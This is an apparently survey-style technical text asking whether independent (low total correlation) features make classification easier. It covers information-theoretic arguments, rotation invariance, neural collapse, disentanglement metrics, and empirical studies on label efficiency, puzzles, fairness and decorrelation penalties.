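People can sometimes recognise a problem in a data set from a feature that is not fully disentangled. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) uses a beta-VAE to find misleading cues in a data set. It picks out features strongly related to a class label, and a person then looks at how the image changes as each one varies. In one example, a single feature changed both the appearance of the lungs and an irrelevant property such as their position.

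A model can also combine independence with human concepts. In Ross and colleagues' digit experiment, the easiest model to use had both a TC penalty and digit labels. They did not test a model with labels but no TC penalty, so the experiment does not show how much the penalty contributed.

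## Whether independent features make a classifier's job easier in theory

Achille and Soatto argue that low total correlation (TC) should simplify a classifier's rule because, if the features are independent, "no information will be present in the higher-order correlations" between them, and the classifier can ignore combinations of features. The argument leaves out the label. TC measures dependence across the whole data set, but a classifier can also use dependence that differs between classes, and those differences can cancel when the classes are pooled.

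### Total correlation and the label

The definitions of TC(z) and TC(z|y) differ only in whether the entropies are conditional on the label. Subtracting one from the other gives

TC(z) − TC(z|y) = Σᵢ [H(zᵢ) − H(zᵢ|y)] − [H(z) − H(z|y)].

Each bracket is a mutual information, so

TC(z) = TC(z|y) + Σᵢ I(zᵢ; y) − I(z; y).

The sum counts what the features reveal about the label one by one, and the last term counts what they reveal together. If the features are independent, TC(z) is zero and

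Σᵢ I(zᵢ; y) = I(z; y) − TC(z|y) ≤ H(y).

If features are independent, the amounts of information they each carry about the label therefore add up to at most H(y) bits. For a balanced yes-or-no label, the limit is 1 bit, however many features there are. If several features each predict such a label well, their individual amounts add up to more than 1 bit, so the features must be dependent, and their TC is at least the excess.

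### Two sensors and a vote

Suppose the label is a fair coin toss and a sensor reports it correctly 90% of the time. After a reading, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so the sensor carries 0.531 bits about the label. A second sensor is equally accurate, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's given the label. Adding their information separately gives 1.062 bits, more than the 1 bit the label contains. The sensors agree 82% of the time, so their total correlation is 0.320 bits. Subtracting this overlap leaves 0.742 bits that they carry together about the label.

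We can remove the dependence by keeping the first sensor's reading and replacing the second with a feature that records whether the two agree. No information is lost, because the first reading and the agreement feature determine the second reading. The sensors agree 82% of the time whatever the first reading is, so the two new features are independent. The agreement rate is also 82% whatever the label is, so the agreement feature alone carries no information about the label.

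| Features | TC | TC within classes | Bits about the label, one by one | Bits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors | 0.320 | 0 | 0.531 and 0.531 | 0.742 |
| First sensor and agreement | 0 | 0.211 | 0.531 and 0 | 0.742 |

The recoding makes the best rule more complicated. If each reading is written as +1 or −1, the log-odds of the label are ln 9 × (z₁ + z₂), which a linear classifier can compute. If a is +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, then z₂ = a z₁ and the log-odds become ln 9 × (z₁ + a z₁). A linear classifier cannot multiply two features, so it does best by ignoring a. Its average loss is then 0.469 bits, the same as with the first sensor alone, compared with 0.258 bits for the original pair.

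A second sensor can make the classifier more confident, but its best accuracy is still 90% because it has to guess when the two sensors disagree. With a third sensor of the same kind, a majority vote is 97.2% accurate, and with five sensors it is 99.1% accurate. The three sensors have a TC of 0.731 bits. No two features in an independent set could each be as informative about this label as one sensor.

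Labels with more classes leave more room for independent features. Sixteen equally common classes have an entropy of 4 bits, so four independent yes-or-no features can identify the class exactly, with a TC of zero. But if each feature is wrong 10% of the time, all four are right only 65.6% of the time. Taking three noisy copies of each feature and a vote within each group raises this to 89.3%. The twelve features have a TC of 2.92 bits, and their redundancy lets the vote correct errors.

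### Labels that depend on combinations

In the recoded pair, one feature was still useful alone. When the label is the XOR of two independent fair bits, neither bit alone helps predict it. The two bits have 1 bit of dependence within each class but are independent when the classes are pooled. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right. Adding the XOR as a third feature raises the TC to 1 bit, but the classifier can then predict the label from that feature alone.

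Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues (2017), in *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization*, use this example to separate independence from synergy, which is information that appears only when features are combined. The simplest measure of synergy is the whole minus the sum of the parts, I(z; y) − Σᵢ I(zᵢ; y). It is 1 bit for the XOR label and −0.320 bits for the two sensors. In terms of this measure, the identity above becomes

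TC(z) = TC(z|y) − synergy.

Redundancy between features lowers the measure, so synergy and redundancy can cancel out and leave a value of zero. Ver Steeg and colleagues therefore train with a different measure, which compares the correct prediction with one that treats the features as independent given the variable they predict.

They illustrate the idea with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colours. Something "grue" is green by day and blue by night, and something "bleen" is the reverse. To work out an object's present colour, a speaker of this language has to know both whether it is grue or bleen and whether it is day or night. But if grue jellyfish are poisonous and bleen ones are harmless, the warning is simpler in the invented words. If grue/bleen and day/night are independent and evenly split, "grue, day" and "green, day" are both independent pairs of features. TC is zero for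 both, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The better pair depends on the label, which does not appear in the formula for TC.

Ver Steeg and colleagues trained several methods, without class labels, on images of 149 three-letter English words. Ideally, each feature would represent one letter position, although the letters are dependent ("t" is often followed by "h"). The methods were scored on a scale from 0, when each feature represents only one position, to about 1.10, when features are spread evenly over all three. Independent component analysis (ICA) scored 0.82, the two low-synergy methods scored 0.56 and 0.67, and an ordinary autoencoder scored 1.07. ICA is linear and the other methods are not, so the difference between 0.82 and 0.56 may not be due to synergy alone.

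### What naive Bayes needs

Naive Bayes is a classifier that adds up separate evidence from each feature. For two classes, it computes

log [p(y=1)/p(y=0)] + Σᵢ log [p(zᵢ|y=1)/p(zᵢ|y=0)].

By Bayes' rule, the correct log-odds depend on the ratio of the joint probabilities, p(z|y=1)/p(z|y=0). This ratio splits into one factor per feature if the features are independent within each class, that is, if the total correlation TC(z|y) is zero. The overall distribution p(z) cancels out of the log-odds, so independence across the whole data set makes no difference.

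The two sensors meet this condition despite their TC of 0.320 bits, but two copies of the same sensor do not. With two copies, naive Bayes would count the same evidence twice and assign a probability of 98.8% to a reading that is right 90% of the time.

With two classes, independence overall actually conflicts with independence within classes. Let π be the share of class 1, and let Δᵢ(a) be the difference between the two classes in the probability that feature i has the value a. If two features are independent within each class, then

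p(z₁=a, z₂=b) − p(z₁=a) p(z₂=b) = π(1 − π) Δ₁(a) Δ₂(b).

The left-hand side is zero for every a and b only if one of the features has the same distribution in both classes. Features that are independent in both senses can therefore include at most one that is informative about the label. When two features are informative, a penalty on TC conflicts with the naive Bayes assumption.

Independence within classes is sufficient for a simple rule but not necessary. For example, suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian features, so their total correlation is zero, and the label is positive when z₁ + z₂ > 0. The rule is linear, although the features are dependent within each class. If the label is instead positive when z₁z₂ > 0, no linear rule works, even though the features and their total correlation are unchanged.

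### Mixing that a linear classifier can undo

Suppose an invertible matrix A mixes the features z, so that the classifier receives Az instead. For any weights on z, there are weights on Az that give exactly the same scores. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximum-likelihood training without a penalty therefore leads to the same predictions from either set of features, provided the best fit is unique.

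In the earlier example of height and foot length, an unpenalised logistic regression would make the same predictions from the two measurements as from their independent sum and difference. A linear map can make any jointly Gaussian features independent, unless some are exact combinations of others. Removing all of their TC in this way would not change such a classifier's predictions. With an L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, rotating the features still doesn't change the predictions, although stretching them can.

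The choice of axes matters for learning methods that favour solutions with few features. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to set many of them to zero. If only position matters, the weights on position and colour might be (1, 0), with an L1 penalty of 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the same rule needs weights of (0.71, 0.71), and the penalty rises to 1.41. With 100 features, a rotation can spread one relevant feature over all of them, which raises the penalty from 1 to 10. Rotation also affects decision trees that test one feature at a time. A tree can check whether position is above zero with one test, but in the rotated features the boundary is diagonal, and the tree needs several tests to approximate it with a staircase.

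### How many examples a learner needs

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, worked out how much this preference reduces the number of training examples a learner needs. A learner is rotation-invariant if rotating the training and test inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty or no penalty is rotation-invariant, and so are most support vector machines and ordinary neural networks whose random starting weights favour no direction. L1 logistic regression, naive Bayes and decision trees that test one feature at a time are not rotation-invariant.

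Let n be the number of features, of which only a few matter. Ng proved two results.

1. L1 logistic regression needs a number of examples that grows only with log n, if the other quantities in the problem stay fixed.
2. For any rotation-invariant learner, there is a problem in which a threshold on a single feature determines the label, yet reaching an error rate of ε takes a number of examples at least proportional to n/ε.

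Going from a thousand features to a million doubles log n but multiplies n by a thousand. The second proof starts from a standard result that some linear rule in n dimensions takes a number of examples at least proportional to n to learn. Rotating the problem turns this rule into a threshold on the first feature, and a rotation-invariant learner does no better on the rotated version. In simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the error of logistic regression with an L1 penalty stayed low even with 1,000 features, while the error with an L2 penalty quickly approached 50% as the number of features grew.

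Ng counts any method that first re-expresses its inputs with ICA as rotation-invariant, because ICA replaces the original axes with ones chosen to be independent. The worst-case bound therefore still applies to whatever learner follows ICA, but ICA may do well when the relevant factors are independent and not Gaussian.

A newer result keeps the features independent throughout. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, assume d independent standard Gaussian features, of which s affect the label through a logistic model. They consider training sets with more examples than features. The excess risk is the average logistic loss above the lowest achievable value. With n now standing for the number of examples, it is

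- at least of order (d − 1)/n for any rotation-invariant learner;
- at most of order s log d / n for a simple learner that writes each weight as a product, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and trains the two factors by gradient descent.

With 1,000 features and five relevant ones, d − 1 is 999 and s log d is about 35, though the theorems omit constants that also affect the comparison. The product form helps because a weight changes faster once its factors have grown, so the irrelevant weights tend to stay near zero. The gap comes from randomness in the labels. If each example came with the true probability of its label, even a rotation-invariant learner could recover the weights exactly. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) had found a similar gap for linear problems with noisy targets.

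Rotating the inputs used by Ghosh and colleagues would leave the total correlation at zero, but the label would then usually depend on all d features, so the second learner would lose its guarantee. The benefit therefore comes from having the relevant factors on separate axes, which independence alone does not ensure.

Lachapelle and colleagues show the same thing with strongly dependent factors. They simulated 100 Gaussian factors in which neighbours had a correlation of 0.9, and made the target a noisy linear function of a few of them. They then compared regressions trained on the factors themselves with regressions trained on a random rotation of them. When 5% of the factors mattered, the Lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) explained more than half the variance from the unrotated factors with only 25 examples, and almost none from the rotated ones. It reached its best performance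 with 50 examples on the unrotated factors and 150 on the rotated ones. Ridge regression (which uses an L2 penalty) did equally well on both. The advantage of the unrotated factors shrank when 80% of the factors mattered, and with enough examples all the methods performed similarly.

The unrotated factors have a TC of about 82 nats by the Gaussian formula. No rotation has a higher TC, because the factors all have the same variance, which maximises the sum of their separate entropies. The unrotated factors, with which the Lasso needed two-thirds fewer examples, were therefore at least as dependent as the rotated features.

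Sparse prediction can also help find such axes. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if a network learns features for many tasks, and each task's predictor may use no more features than the task needs, the best features match the true factors up to order and scale. The theorem allows the factors to be statistically dependent, but it requires varied tasks. For each factor, the tasks that don't depend on it must together depend on all the others.

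### Neural collapse

The last layer of an accurate classifier gives another reason to doubt that a simple rule needs independent features. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three network architectures on seven data sets, continuing after the training error had reached zero. They found a pattern they called neural collapse, which *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* describes in four parts.

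1. The features of all training images in a class move towards the average for that class.
2. The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1).
3. The weights of the final classifier line up with these averages.
4. The classifier picks the class with the nearest average.

A nearest-average rule is about as simple as a rule can be, yet the features are highly dependent. With four classes, the averages form a tetrahedron, for example

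(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

The third feature is always the product of the first two, so if the classes are equally common, the features form the XOR triple again, with a TC of 1 bit. Rotating the tetrahedron until every feature takes four different values raises the TC to 4 bits but leaves the distances between classes unchanged.

Dropping the third, dependent feature would leave two independent features, with the classes at the corners of a square. A linear classifier could still tell the classes apart, but neighbouring ones would be 90 degrees apart instead of 109.5. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) recounts that, in simplified models that treat the last-layer features as free variables, the collapsed arrangement is the unique optimum for training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It also cites a proof that collapse is optimal in residual networks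 and transformers.

Complete collapse supports Achille and Soatto's account of invariance, but not of independence. On the training images, the features encode only the class, so they are minimal and invariant to every nuisance. But if a collapsed layer has many informative features, its total correlation is high because each feature repeats information about the same label.

Later work found limits to this pattern. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained about 3,900 small image classifiers and found that collapse needed weight decay and depended on how the optimiser applied it. Collapse appeared with stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, but not with AdamW, a common variant that shrinks the weights in a separate step. In one comparison, spread within classes fell almost as much with AdamW (97.2%) as with Adam (99.5%),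 but the distance of the class averages from their ideal arrangement fell by 32% with AdamW and 64% with Adam.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites models of deeper networks in which a lower-dimensional arrangement can be better than the symmetric one. Papyan and colleagues wrote in AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) that they observed collapse on test images too, but at a much slower rate. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* says that inspection of real networks' feature layers does not support the idea that each class shrinks to a point.

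TC can be high without complete collapse. If 20 features each carry half a bit about a label with ten equally common classes, these amounts add up to 10 bits. The label has only 3.32 bits of entropy, so the features' TC must be at least 10 − 3.32 = 6.68 bits, however much the images within a class differ.

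## Evidence on accuracy and on the number of labels needed

In theory, some learners can learn from fewer labels when each feature tracks one relevant factor, but low total correlation (TC) does not guarantee any reduction. To test this on trained networks, researchers must measure how well the features match the factors and how well a later model performs with those features. The first is harder, and some of the disagreement about the evidence comes from how researchers measure it.

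### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG) together with beta-TCVAE. It starts from a table of how much information each feature has about each factor, so it needs data whose factors are known. For each factor, MIG takes the difference between the two most informative features and divides it by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all K factors:

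MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(best feature; factor k) − I(second-best feature; factor k) ] / H(factor k).

The eight equally likely toy pictures from earlier have 1 bit each of position, size and colour. An encoder for them could have three features. The first is position, the second has four values, one for each combination of size and colour, and the third is a copy of the first. The table gives the information in bits.

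| Factor | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Size | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The MIG is 2/3. The copy of position lowers the score, but the mixing of size and colour in z₂ does not, because z₂ is the only feature that carries information about either factor.

### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

In 2018 Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores, together called DCI. A model, often a set of boosted trees (many small decision trees added together), learns to predict each factor from the features. The scores use a table of how much the model relies on each feature. For the same encoder, if the trees use both copies of position equally, the table is:

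| Factor | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Size | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disentanglement | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | |

To compute disentanglement, each feature's column is rescaled to add up to 1 and treated as a probability distribution. The feature's score is 1 minus the entropy of that distribution. The base of the logarithm is the number of factors, so the highest possible entropy is 1. Column z₂ is split evenly between size and colour, so its score is 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37. The overall score is the average of the feature scores, weighted by each feature's share of the total importance: (1/6)(1) + (2/3)(0.37) + (1/6)(1) = 0.58.

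Completeness is calculated the same way along the rows and measures whether one feature is enough for each factor. It averages 0.79 here. Informativeness is the model's error in predicting the factors, which is zero for this encoder.

MIG therefore measures something closer to completeness than to disentanglement. Without the extra copy of position, the encoder would have a perfect MIG even though z₂ would still mix two factors.

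### Scores that also measure information

Suppose a different encoder has one feature for each factor, but each feature is wrong 10% of the time. The factors are perfectly separated, since no feature has any information about another factor. But each feature has only 0.53 bits of information about its own factor, so the MIG is 0.53. The first encoder scores higher, at 0.67, despite its duplicated and mixed features, because it holds more information.

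DCI disentanglement is less sensitive to this problem because it uses relative importance. With ideal estimates, the noisy encoder would score 1. But when data is limited and the right feature carries little signal, the trees may also rely on chance patterns in the other features, which lowers the score.

A correlation between disentanglement scores and accuracy may therefore reflect how much information the features contain, or how easily a model can extract it, rather than how that information is divided among the features. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, raised this concern about earlier results on predicting single factors.

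### How far the scores disagree

MIG and DCI disentanglement ranked the two 3D Shapes models mentioned earlier in opposite orders. One model had half the MIG of the other, but Locatello and colleagues thought it might be better disentangled, because a feature in the higher-MIG model also changed the shape slightly.

Across the models tested, most scores were strongly correlated on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other data sets. The exception was modularity, which measures whether each feature has information about at most one factor and was often inconsistent with the other scores.

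Part of the disagreement comes from the tables that the scores summarise. For one model of 3D Shapes, object colour and size appeared to be the most entangled factors in the tree-based table, while viewing angle and wall colour did in the mutual information table. Applying the same formula to different tables could also change the ranking of models. Locatello and colleagues recommend DCI, preferably calculated from both kinds of table. They found the scores fairly stable with 10,000 labelled images but much less stable with 100.

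### Correlated factors can make mixed features look separate

Scores can also fail when the factors are correlated. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested scores on encoders they had built by hand, so they knew exactly how each feature related to the factors. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a common score in identifiability research, failed worst when factors were correlated. MCC pairs each factor with a different feature to maximize the average strength of their correlations.

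Suppose the factors are height h and foot length f, each with variance 1, and an encoder outputs the features 2h + f and h + 2f, which both mix the factors. If h and f are independent, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 2/√5, or about 0.89. If their correlation is 0.8, the same encoder has an MCC of about 0.98, because a mixture of two strongly correlated factors also correlates strongly with each of them.

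Joshi and colleagues derive that the MCC of a mixed encoder approaches 1 as the correlation between factors approaches 1. In their tests, mixed features scored as high as 0.97. The MCC may not approach 1 when the weights in a mixture cancel. For the sum and difference of h and f, it falls from 0.71 to 0.63 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, because the difference becomes less like either measurement.

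DCI disentanglement had the opposite flaw. Its scores for mixed encoders were so close to zero that these were hard to distinguish from encoders with no useful information, even though a linear model could have recovered every factor from the mixed encoders' outputs.

Other errors appeared when there were many features. DCI disentanglement for one kind of linear mixture rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features increased from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. MCC could also be high by chance. Random noise had an MCC of 0.83 when there were as many features as factors and half as many features as samples. Joshi and colleagues suggest always reporting the score of a random encoder for comparison.

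### Predicting factors from 14,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested whether higher disentanglement scores were associated with better predictions or with needing fewer labels. The longer version of their study adds an eighth data set to the comparison of six VAE methods described earlier, bringing the total to 14,400 models. The data sets are dSprites, three variants with random colours or backgrounds, 3D Shapes, and pictures of cars, toys and a robot arm.

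For each model, they trained a separate classifier to predict each factor from the mean features. They used both logistic regression and boosted trees, with training sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images, and averaged the accuracy over the factors.

Most disentanglement scores rose with accuracy on dSprites and its variants, and to some extent on 3D Shapes. On other data sets the relation was weaker or absent. Even the positive results are hard to interpret, because DCI gets its importance table by training boosted trees to predict the factors from 10,000 images, which is almost the same procedure as the accuracy test.

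Locatello and colleagues measured the need for labels by dividing each model's accuracy with 100 training images by its accuracy with 10,000. This ratio was not reliably higher for models with higher disentanglement scores, as it should have been if disentangled features reduced the number of labels needed. The clearest exception was 3D Shapes with boosted trees, where models with higher MIG and DCI scores had higher ratios. There was also some sign of this on the pictures of cars.

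The difference between the two classifiers fits the theory, since rotating the features affects decision trees but not logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

A high ratio does not necessarily mean high accuracy. A model with 25% accuracy from 100 images and 27% from 10,000 has a ratio of 0.93, while one with 60% and 90% has a ratio of only 0.67, despite being far more accurate at both sizes. In the study, some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios on one dSprites variant because they performed poorly however many labels the classifier had.

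Locatello and colleagues also compared accuracy with TC, which they estimated from Gaussian fits to the mean features and to the sampled features. The correlation of accuracy with unsupervised measures such as TC ranged from mildly negative to mildly positive, depending on the data set. They found too little evidence that lowering the TC of the sampled features helps later tasks.

This is the largest direct test of TC described here, but it does not isolate the effect of TC. A stronger beta-VAE penalty, for instance, lowers the information in the features as well as the TC of the samples. The loss of information could hide a real benefit from independence, and some other difference between models could produce an apparent benefit.

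Locatello and colleagues note several limitations. Their methods did not reliably produce disentangled features, so models trained with more supervision might give different results. All the data sets had a few independent factors with evenly distributed values, and most of the images were synthetic. The models all used the same convolutional design with ten features. Predicting one factor at a time is also easy, and a task that requires comparing factors might depend more on how the features are arranged.

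### Visual puzzles

Van Steenkiste and colleagues tested such a task, using puzzles that resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a type of intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver must choose the missing picture from six candidates. One, two or three factors stay constant along each row. For example, if colour and size stay constant, the missing object must match the colour and size of the other objects in its row.

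Separate features might help because, if colour has its own feature, the solver can check a single number to see whether colour stays the same along a row. If the features are instead (p + c)/√2 and (p − c)/√2, where p is position and c is colour, both change when position changes, even if colour is constant. A neural network can learn to undo the mixing, but this may take more examples.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues used 360 VAEs, half trained on 3D Shapes and half on a modified version of dSprites. For each VAE, they trained ten relation networks, which compare pictures in pairs, to solve the puzzles from the frozen features, making 3,600 networks in total. Each network trained for 100,000 steps, with 32 newly generated puzzles per step.

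Up to about 20,000 training steps, solvers were more accurate when the VAE had a higher disentanglement score. The relation was strongest for the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores, which test how the features respond when one factor is held fixed. It was slightly weaker for DCI disentanglement and fairly weak for MIG. The FactorVAE score predicted accuracy much better than the VAE's reconstruction error did. Since nearly all the models reconstructed the images well, van Steenkiste and colleagues concluded that the arrangement of the information, not just its amount, had made learning faster.

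By 100,000 steps the relation had mostly disappeared, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. This suggests that a solver trained on enough examples can use mixed features but cannot recover missing information.

The "few samples" that gave this benefit are few only by the standards of this task. At 32 puzzles per step, 20,000 steps use 640,000 labelled puzzles, and the whole run uses 3.2 million. The result shows faster learning of a difficult comparison, but not that people with 100 labelled images would gain anything.

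Locatello and colleagues later repeated the 3D Shapes test with models trained on pairs of images that shared some factors. As before, models with a lower training reconstruction loss led to better puzzle solving, but only with smaller numbers of puzzles.

### Comparing features with similar information

Reconstruction error is an imperfect measure of how much information the features contain, because an object that matters greatly to the puzzle may cover few pixels. In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) measured informativeness more directly, as the accuracy of linear models trained to predict each factor from the features. They argue that van Steenkiste and colleagues had underestimated this accuracy and so made informativeness look less important than it was.

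Nai and colleagues also included encoders that weren't designed to be disentangled. They trained 360 VAEs, and another 360 encoders using BYOL, a self-supervised method that prevents collapse with a slowly changing copy of the encoder. For each encoder, they trained five relation networks and five transformers to solve the puzzles, for a total of 7,200 solvers. They trained each solver for 10,000 steps, well within the period when disentanglement had seemed to help.

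The table shows the accuracy of the best encoder of each type. The last column gives its score on MED, a measure of disentanglement that allows comparisons between encoders with different numbers of features. The two values are for the encoders that worked best with the relation network and with the transformer.

| Puzzles and encoder | Relation network | Transformer | MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, VAE | 84.8% | 87.0% | 0.60 and 0.68 |
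| 3D Shapes, BYOL | 87.1% | 88.0% | 0.13 and 0.12 |
| Modified dSprites, VAE | 68.7% | 66.4% | 0.29 and 0.29 |
| Modified dSprites, BYOL | 72.2% | 78.1% | 0.13 and 0.13 |

BYOL did better in every comparison despite being much less disentangled. Some of its advantages were small compared with the variation between solvers. On 3D Shapes, BYOL's advantage was 1 point, while the five transformers using the best VAE had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Still, the results show that a good solver does not need one feature per factor, even early in training.

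VAEs and BYOL differ in much more than disentanglement, so comparisons among encoders with similar informativeness are more relevant. Nai and colleagues found little extra benefit from disentanglement once they matched informativeness closely. They conclude that earlier studies had found a benefit because disentangled features also tended to be more informative.

Their measure does not hold all the information fixed, however, because linear accuracy depends on how the features represent a factor as well as on whether they contain it. In the XOR example, two bits determine the label completely, but a linear model cannot predict it from them. Matching linear accuracy therefore also partly matches how the features represent the factors. The study gives good evidence that aligning factors with individual features adds little when a linear model can already recover them. It gives less evidence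 about untangling factors that are present in a complicated nonlinear form.

In simulations, researchers can isolate the effect of separating the features by rotating them, which mixes them without losing any information. In the regression experiments of Lachapelle and colleagues, rotation hurt the Lasso but not ridge regression. Together with the puzzle results, this suggests that the benefit of separate features depends heavily on the learner.

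### Fairness when the sensitive factor is unknown

Separate features might also help a classifier ignore something that should not affect its predictions. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) studied this in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, using 12,600 VAEs from the earlier comparison, trained on seven data sets. For every pair of factors, they treated one as the label and the other as a sensitive attribute. They then trained boosted trees on 10,000 examples to predict the label, without giving them the sensitive attribute.

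They called predictions fair when their distribution was the same for every value of the sensitive attribute. Their measure of unfairness is the average distance between the overall distribution of predictions and the distribution for each value:

unfairness = (1/|S|) Σₛ ½ Σ_y | p(ŷ = y) − p(ŷ = y | s) |,

where ŷ is the prediction and S is the set of values of the sensitive attribute.

Predictions can be unfair even if the label and the attribute are independent. Suppose 60% of the shapes on each side, left and right, are red, but shadow hides the colour of every shape on the right. The most accurate rule predicts the true colour on the left and "red" for everything on the right. It predicts red for 60% of the shapes on the left, 100% on the right and 80% overall. Each side differs from the overall rate by 20 percentage points, so the rule's unfairness is 0.2.

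Rearranging the features could not solve this problem, because the image does not contain the colour information. Better information about the label would make the predictions both fairer and more accurate. In other cases, separating the factors could make it easier for the classifier to ignore the sensitive one.

Unfairness reached 0.15 to 0.25 on five of the seven data sets. Higher scores on every disentanglement measure except modularity went with fairer predictions on all seven, and the relation was strongest for DCI disentanglement. But more accurate classifiers were also fairer, so Locatello and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. For each model, they took the five other models closest in accuracy and subtracted those models' average disentanglement score and average unfairness from the model's own.

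Matching models on accuracy weakened the relation between disentanglement and fairness but did not remove it. Higher beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores no longer went with greater fairness on 3D Shapes, nor did higher MIG or DCI disentanglement scores on the pictures of toys. The remaining correlation supports some benefit beyond accuracy, though models with the same accuracy can still differ in what their features contain. The correlation also depends on which models the study included.

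Locatello and colleagues tried a simpler method, choosing the most accurate classifier from models trained with the same seed. The chosen classifier was fairer than a randomly selected one 84.2% of the time. In all these tests, however, the label and the sensitive factor were independent, which avoids the conflict between invariance and accuracy described earlier.

### Penalising covariance in a classifier

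The studies so far train the features without labels and use them later. A more direct test adds the penalty while training the classifier itself. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, did this with a penalty called DeCov:

L = ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²,

where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between two hidden features over a batch of training examples. They had noticed that larger training sets and dropout reduced both overfitting and covariance, and wanted to know whether reducing the covariance directly would help.

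Their clearest experiment put two handwritten digits side by side and trained a network to recognise both. In training, the right digit was between 5 and 9 whenever the left digit was between 0 and 4, and could be any digit otherwise. The left digit therefore provided about 0.31 bits of information about the right one. In the test images the digits were independent, so a network that relied on this link would make mistakes.

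The table gives the average test accuracy over four runs. All the networks had almost perfect training accuracy.

| Training | Left digit | Right digit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 97.94% | 96.75% |
| Dropout | 98.45% | 97.39% |
| Dropout and DeCov | 98.59% | 97.81% |
| DeCov | 98.74% | 97.99% |

DeCov alone raised accuracy on the right digit by 1.2 points and on the left by 0.8. We would expect the larger gain on the right if the penalty made the network rely less on the misleading link. Tuning an ordinary penalty on large weights did not have the same effect.

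Cogswell and colleagues also tested DeCov on standard image datasets, including ImageNet. They report that it always reduced overfitting and almost always maintained or improved accuracy on new images. This is better evidence for a supervised penalty than the correlations in the VAE studies, because Cogswell and colleagues changed the penalty and observed the result.

The DeCov result is still not a test of TC. Like other covariance penalties, DeCov ignores some nonlinear dependence, and halving every feature would divide the penalty by 16 without changing the TC. The penalty can also change which information the network learns. In the digit experiment, it may have helped only by discouraging the network from relying on a misleading correlation to predict one digit from the other, rather than by making all 500 hidden features independent.

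### A TC term that leaves out most of the dependence

Wu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness and Generality of NLP Models Using Disentangled Representations*, added a term they called total correlation to text models. They started with a variational information bottleneck, a version of the information bottleneck with noisy features. The extra term was

TC(z|x) = Σᵢ H(zᵢ|x) − H(z|x).

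TC(z|x) measures the dependence among the features given the input x, whereas the TC penalties in VAEs apply to dependence across the whole data set. For example, if two features both measure how positive a review is, each with its own independent noise, they are strongly dependent across many reviews. For any single review, only the noise varies, so TC(z|x) is zero.

If an encoder adds independent noise to every feature, as most VAEs do, the term is always zero and cannot affect training. Changing its weight did affect the results, so the program must have computed something other than this simplest reading of the formula. On film reviews, accuracy was 89.3% without the term, 89.5% with a weight of 0.15 and 86.2% with a weight of 0.30.

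The next table compares an ordinary model, the bottleneck alone, and the bottleneck with the extra term. In the first four rows, the models were trained on one kind of text and tested on another, such as training on Yelp reviews and testing on Amazon reviews. In the last two rows, the models judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, before and after an attacker replaced words with synonyms.

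| Task | Ordinary | Bottleneck | With extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising names | 97.88% | 98.02% | 98.33% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 90.12% | 90.85% | 91.43% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 87.4% | 88.5% | 89.8% |
| Detecting fake reviews | 87.5% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Sentence pairs, original | 90.5% | 89.4% | 89.9% |
| Sentence pairs, attacked | 43.1% | 56.5% | 62.4% |

The extra term improved on the bottleneck alone in every row, but some differences are tiny. The test for fake reviews had 400 examples, so a gain of 0.7 points means about three more correct answers. On the original texts, the full method was more accurate than the ordinary model in only two of seven comparisons. Its main advantage was on changed or unfamiliar text.

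The gains do not show that independent features improve classification, because the training objective also rewards each feature for predicting the label on its own. Features that each predict the same label well must depend on one another, so the objective can encourage dependence across the data set even while it penalises dependence given the input.

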